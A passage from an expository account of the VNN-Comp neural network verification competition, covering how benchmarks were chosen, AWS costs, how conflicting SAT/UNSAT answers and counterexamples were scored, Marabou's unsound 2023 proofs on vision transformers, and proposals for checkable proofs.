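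In 2026, Konstantin Kaulen introduced a benchmark to address the lack of difficult problems. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each of six image classifiers, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. He then chose ten properties per classifier: two that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100, three that took 100 to 1,000, and three that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in time. The resulting 60 instances leave verifiers room to improve. But because Kaulen measured difficulty with one competitor's tool, the benchmark includes 18 problems that this tool had already failed to solve, which may favour verifiers that work differently.

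Since 2024 the organisers have also divided the benchmarks into two tracks, as Brix and colleagues describe in that year's report. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. Any other benchmark with at least one vote goes into the extended track, which has its own ranking. New teams can concentrate on the regular track without losing points on the most unusual problems, and the proposers of those problems still get results. The vote may favour benchmarks that most tools can already handle. In 2026 there were 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN had the best result on all 6 extended ones.

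### From Amazon to local servers

By 2025 the platform was also available outside Brix's own website. A page headed "VNN-Comp 2025" on a Technical University of Munich server invited researchers to create an account and submit a tool or benchmark.

Offering free testing became expensive as the competition grew. Each tool could run for at most 72 hours on the 12 scored benchmarks in 2022, and for at most 147.5 hours across the two tracks in 2026. At three dollars an hour, a tool that ran out of time on every 2026 instance would cost about $440, and 13 such tools about $5,750. The final evaluation probably cost less, because tools solve many instances early and skip some benchmarks, but every test run adds to the total cost.

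Sponsors have covered the computing costs in recent years. The 2025 sponsors were CEA List, which develops PyRAT, and MathWorks, which makes the MATLAB software that CORA and NNV require. The 2026 sponsors were MathWorks and the company SafeIntelligence.

That year the organisers released the platform's code for local use because of the cost of AWS, according to Ladner and colleagues. Earlier code was already public, but installing it still required an Amazon account because the website ran the tools on Amazon machines. The new version can run them on a laboratory's own server, inside a Docker container, an isolated software environment that imitates a fresh machine. Teams can then find most installation errors before using the competition's budget.

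The release could also help with an older plan to accept tools all year round, which Brix and colleagues suggested in their overview so that the results would always reflect the current state of research. They saw two obstacles: teams could tune their tools on instances that were already public, and somebody would have to pay for the machines. Local servers reduce the cost, but running times from different laboratories' servers are hard to compare. Ladner and colleagues present the local version as a way to test tools before submission, and add that it will make moving the competition itself away from AWS easier.

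## Checking counterexamples and settling disagreements

When one verifier answers SAT and another answers UNSAT on the same instance, one of them is wrong, and the organisers have to decide which. They rarely know the correct answer beforehand. A SAT answer is easy to check if the tool supplies its counterexample, because anyone can run the network on that input and check the output. In 2021 tools did not have to supply one, so the organisers settled conflicts by comparing the tools' answers.

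### Counting answers in 2021

Bak and colleagues considered two ways to settle disagreements between tools. In a majority vote, they would treat the more common answer as correct and penalise every tool that gave the other one. Under "odd one out", they would penalise a tool only if it disagreed with all the others, and would exclude the instance from scoring in any other conflict.

| Answers on one instance | Majority vote | Odd one out |
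|---|---|---|
| 4 UNSAT, 1 SAT | Penalty for the SAT tool | Penalty for the SAT tool |
| 3 UNSAT, 2 SAT | Penalty for both SAT tools | Instance ignored |
| 1 UNSAT, 1 SAT | No majority | Instance ignored |

Both methods can penalize the only tool that is right. Some counterexamples are hard to find, and if only one of five tools finds one, that tool loses 100 points. Tools can also share a mistake. Five of the twelve entries that year relied on Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for values meeting a set of constraints, so a fault in Gurobi could have led several tools to the same wrong answer.

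The published benchmark scores for 2021 use odd one out. In their overview of the first three years, Brix and colleagues write that a majority vote settled disagreements, but the 2021 report is better evidence because it describes the scoring in detail and links to the scripts. Under odd one out, five tools had a total of 58 mismatches, including 26 for Marabou and 14 for Brix's own tool, Debona. Debona scored −722 points on the learned database indexes, which counted as zero. Bak and colleagues warned that a tool that disagreed with the rest might still have been correct, so it is unclear how many of the 58 mismatches were errors.

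The choice of method also mattered for third place, where ERAN, from ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois, and OVAL, from the University of Oxford, were close. ERAN took 3.7 seconds to start on ordinary processors and 7.1 seconds with a GPU. The standard correction subtracted the shorter time from every run, so ERAN's GPU runs appeared 3.4 seconds slower than they were and it lost speed bonuses. With this correction, OVAL led 582.0 to 581.1, and a different way of judging conflicts could reverse the order. When the organisers subtracted the start-up time for the mode ERAN was actually using, ERAN led 643.4 to 581.8. They gave third place to both.

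### A counterexample for every SAT answer

In 2022 the organisers began requiring any tool that answered SAT to prove it by saving its counterexample to a file, in a new format similar to VNN-LIB.

The earlier toy network returns x and 1 − x for inputs from 0.4 to 0.8, and its first output is required to stay larger than its second. A tool that answers SAT might submit the input 0.45 with the outputs 0.45 and 0.55. The organisers check that 0.45 is in the permitted range, run the network on it, and check that the first output is no larger than the second. If the counterexample passes, every tool that answered UNSAT receives a penalty, no matter how many there are. If it fails, the tool that submitted it receives the penalty instead.

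Müller and colleagues counted 48 penalties in 2022: 41 for CGDTest, 5 for VeraPak, and one each for Marabou and α,β-CROWN. The α,β-CROWN answer was correct, but the competition version of the tool had not saved the counterexample. A strict rule makes sense because the organisers can't tell a lost counterexample from one that never existed.

CGDTest, from the University of Waterloo and the company Borealis AI, starts from a random input and adjusts it step by step until it meets the required conditions. This method can find counterexamples, but its developers describe no way to prove that none exists. Müller and colleagues report that CGDTest often answered UNSAT where other tools had found a counterexample. It still received credit for 304 UNSAT answers, on instances where no other tool had submitted a counterexample, and finished fifth of eleven.

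### Missing and mismatched outputs

A counterexample file was supposed to contain the network's outputs as well as the input. In 2023 some tools omitted the outputs, and others gave outputs that differed from what ONNX Runtime calculated. The rules were unclear about how to handle either case. Brix and colleagues decided to ignore the submitted outputs and judge each counterexample by its input and the outputs ONNX Runtime calculated from it.

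They also published the ranking that would have followed if they had penalised missing or incorrect outputs:

| Tool | Official score | Score with output penalties |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 930.9 | 830.9 |
| Marabou | 594.1 | 531.6 |
| PyRAT | 585.5 | 276.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 547.0 | 469.6 |
| nnenum | 441.9 | 441.9 |
| NNV | 176.4 | 176.4 |
| FastBATLLNN | 100.0 | 100.0 |

PyRAT would have lost more than half its points and dropped from third place to fifth. α,β-CROWN, whose team included Brix that year, would have lost 100 points and still won easily.

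Judging a counterexample by its input alone is reasonable because the input determines the output. If the input breaks the property, a wrong output value in the file doesn't change that. But a mismatch can also mean that the tool loaded the network incorrectly or calculated its output imprecisely. The same fault could affect the tool's UNSAT answers, which come with nothing to check. The organisers kept the input-only rule in later editions.

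The published error counts are hard to interpret because they combine false UNSAT answers, which are much more dangerous for a user, with SAT answers that lacked a valid counterexample. In 2023 NNV had 35 penalties, 27 of them on a benchmark about predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts. Each of the other five tools found counterexamples for the same number of instances on that benchmark. NNV may have wrongly answered UNSAT on all 27, or it may have answered SAT without giving a valid counterexample.

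### Proofs that nobody refuted

The counterexample rule can expose a false UNSAT only if some tool finds a counterexample. Otherwise, the organisers accept the answer. In their overview, Brix and colleagues describe the extreme case, a benchmark in which every property holds. A program that always answered UNSAT immediately would score full marks there, and nobody could show that it was unsound.

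Something similar happened in 2023 on a benchmark of vision transformers, image classifiers with an architecture related to that of language models. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark, which had two networks, 100 images for each and a limit of 100 seconds per image. To make it challenging, the team removed images that a simple bound calculation could already verify and images for which it could find a counterexample. Those easy counterexamples might have exposed a false proof.

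Marabou answered UNSAT on all 200 instances, and α,β-CROWN did so on 79. No tool found a counterexample, so Brix and colleagues credited Marabou with 200 proofs and gave it the full 100 points for the benchmark, while α,β-CROWN received 39.5.

With hindsight, Marabou's running times look oddly uniform. It took 12 to 15 seconds on every image for one network and 53 to 63 seconds on every image for the other, while α,β-CROWN's times on the instances it solved ranged from about 7 to 41 seconds. A verifier that has to search usually needs longer for some images than for others. The uniform times would have been a reason to look more closely, although they don't prove that anything is wrong.

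The α,β-CROWN team later found Marabou to be unsound on this benchmark. The benchmark's networks multiply intermediate values together and use softmax, which turns scores into proportions. Marabou had first calculated bounds and then passed the remaining problem to Gurobi, which could wrongly report that the problem had no solution.

The fault could have changed the ranking considerably. Without the points for this benchmark, Marabou's total would be

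594.1 − 100 = 494.1

and it would drop from second place to fourth, behind PyRAT and NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN would have the best result on the benchmark and rise from 930.9 to 991.4.

This is the lowest Marabou could fall, because a negative benchmark total counts as zero. It would fall that far with 13 demonstrated errors, because 187 correct answers and 13 wrong ones give 1,870 − 1,950 = −80 points. Ten errors would be enough for fourth place if α,β-CROWN's 79 proofs stand. If the organisers had only withdrawn the 121 answers that α,β-CROWN had not confirmed, the two tools would have tied at 790 points and Marabou would have kept its score of 100. The correct ranking therefore depends on how many of the 121 answers were false, which Brix and colleagues do not report.

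The 2023 report still lists Marabou in second place and notes that the results "may be updated in a future version". In the 2024 report, Brix and colleagues repeat the description of the fault unchanged, including that Marabou's developers are looking into it, and add no correction. Marabou did not attempt the vision transformers in 2024, so the description still concerns the 2023 results.

### Near misses and the 2026 rules

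The organisers may find it hard to decide whether a counterexample is valid. Because of rounding, the order of the steps in a calculation can affect its result, so two programs that run the same network can produce slightly different outputs. An input may then break the property in one program but not in the other.

Earlier editions dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that missed a condition by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem. A property may hold for every permitted input but fail for an input just outside the range. One verifier could then correctly prove the property while another submitted an accepted counterexample.

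In 2026 the organisers therefore abolished the tolerance on inputs. They run every submitted input with fixed versions of the software (ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12) and sort the results into three classes:

| Input | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the conditions exactly | Meets the conditions exactly | Full points; other tools' UNSAT answers are wrong |
| Meets the conditions exactly | Misses by at most 0.0001 | Full points; other tools' UNSAT answers can stand |
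| Outside the permitted range | Any | Rejected |

An exact input whose output misses by more than 0.0001 also fails.

Suppose a network returns its input, N(x) = x. The permitted inputs run from 0 to 1, and an output of at least 1.00005 would violate the property. No permitted input produces more than 1, so the property holds and the correct answer is UNSAT. A tool that submits x = 1 as a counterexample misses the output condition by 0.00005, which counts as a near miss and gets full points. If the tool submits x = 1.00005 instead, it meets the output condition, but the organisers reject the counterexample because the input is outside the permitted range.

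A verifier that correctly answers UNSAT on this instance also receives 10 points. Two contradictory answers can still both earn full points, which Ladner and colleagues criticised in the old rules, but a near miss can no longer cause a correct proof to be penalised. They call the new rule a compromise because rejecting near misses outright would penalise tools whose counterexamples are mathematically valid and fail only through rounding.

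A fixed tolerance of 0.0001 also treats networks differently depending on the scale of their outputs. If the example network returned 1,000 times its input and the threshold were 1,000.05, the property would be equivalent to the original. But x = 1 would miss the threshold by 0.05, and the organisers would reject it as a counterexample.

Checking counterexamples with the same software makes the verdicts reproducible, but that software, ONNX Runtime, also rounds its results. Its output may therefore differ from that of exact arithmetic, and a counterexample very close to the boundary may change class because of rounding alone. The hardware can also vary, because the organisers run the check on the processor of the machine that each team chose for its tool.

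### Ways to test an UNSAT answer

None of these rules helps with a false proof that no tool refutes. In the overview, Brix and colleagues suggested requiring a certain share of SAT instances in every benchmark to expose any program that always answers UNSAT. They also suggested a separate category for programs that only look for counterexamples, which would encourage stronger attacks.

A quota of SAT instances does little to test a verifier's proofs if the counterexamples are easy to find. Many verifiers run a quick attack first and attempt a proof only if the attack fails. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore plants counterexamples that attacks tend to miss, by training networks to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and correct, stable answers almost everywhere else. A verifier then has to attempt a proof, and if it answers UNSAT, the planted counterexample shows that it is wrong. The collection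 has 26 networks of several types, including vision transformers, with 206 planted counterexamples.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of this kind for the 2025 competition. According to the team's description, which Kaulen and colleagues print, every instance is SAT and an UNSAT answer probably indicates a bug. The competition version uses only simple networks with fully connected layers, convolutions and ReLUs, so it would probably not have revealed Marabou's 2023 fault, which occurred in networks with softmax and multiplication.

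Disclosing that every instance is SAT also weakens the test. Teams may choose settings for each benchmark, so a team could stop its tool from answering UNSAT on this one. It would gain no points without a counterexample, but it would avoid the penalties and hide the fault. The planted inputs would be more revealing if they were spread among ordinary benchmarks, where developers didn't expect them.

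Another kind of test examines a verifier's intermediate results. ACT, a verifier that first competed in 2026, runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the values it observes lie within the bounds the verifier calculated. In the toy network, the first output exceeds the second by 0.2 to 0.6 when x runs from 0.6 to 0.8. If a faulty verifier calculated a range of 0.3 to 0.6 for this difference, its UNSAT answer would still be correct. But running the network at x = 0.6 would give a difference of 0.2, which is outside that range and would reveal the fault. This check needs no counterexample to the property, but it can miss errors that don't show up on the sampled inputs.

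The most thorough remedy would be to require evidence for UNSAT as well. Brix and colleagues proposed a category in which tools supply a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The proof for the toy network is short: a counterexample would need x ≥ 0.6 and 2x − 1 ≤ 0, but the first condition gives 2x ≥ 1.2 and the second gives 2x ≤ 1, so no x satisfies both. The checker only has to confirm this arithmetic, so nobody has to trust the tool that produced it.

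For a large network, a verifier that uses branch and bound would have to supply such an argument for every subproblem and show that the subproblems cover all permitted inputs. The proof could become very long, and operations such as softmax need more complicated arguments than linear conditions do. A correct checker would still have rejected Gurobi's false reports in 2023, because a false statement has no valid proof.

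A checkable proof also requires an exact statement of what the tool has proved. According to Roy and colleagues, VNN-LIB 1.0's missing semantics made proof certificates difficult to develop, among other problems. Version 2.0 removes part of this obstacle. However, the competition's 2026 rules still award 10 points for an UNSAT answer without a proof.

Brix and colleagues also wrote that few or none of the tools they had seen were safe from rounding errors, and they proposed a benchmark to uncover such errors. A verifier can guard against them by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the true value stays between them. ERAN did this in 2021, except in the work it passed to Gurobi. According to Bak and colleagues, this method could be up to 64 times slower than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The competition awards no extra points for using it, and a tool that does may run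 out of time on instances that a less careful tool solves.
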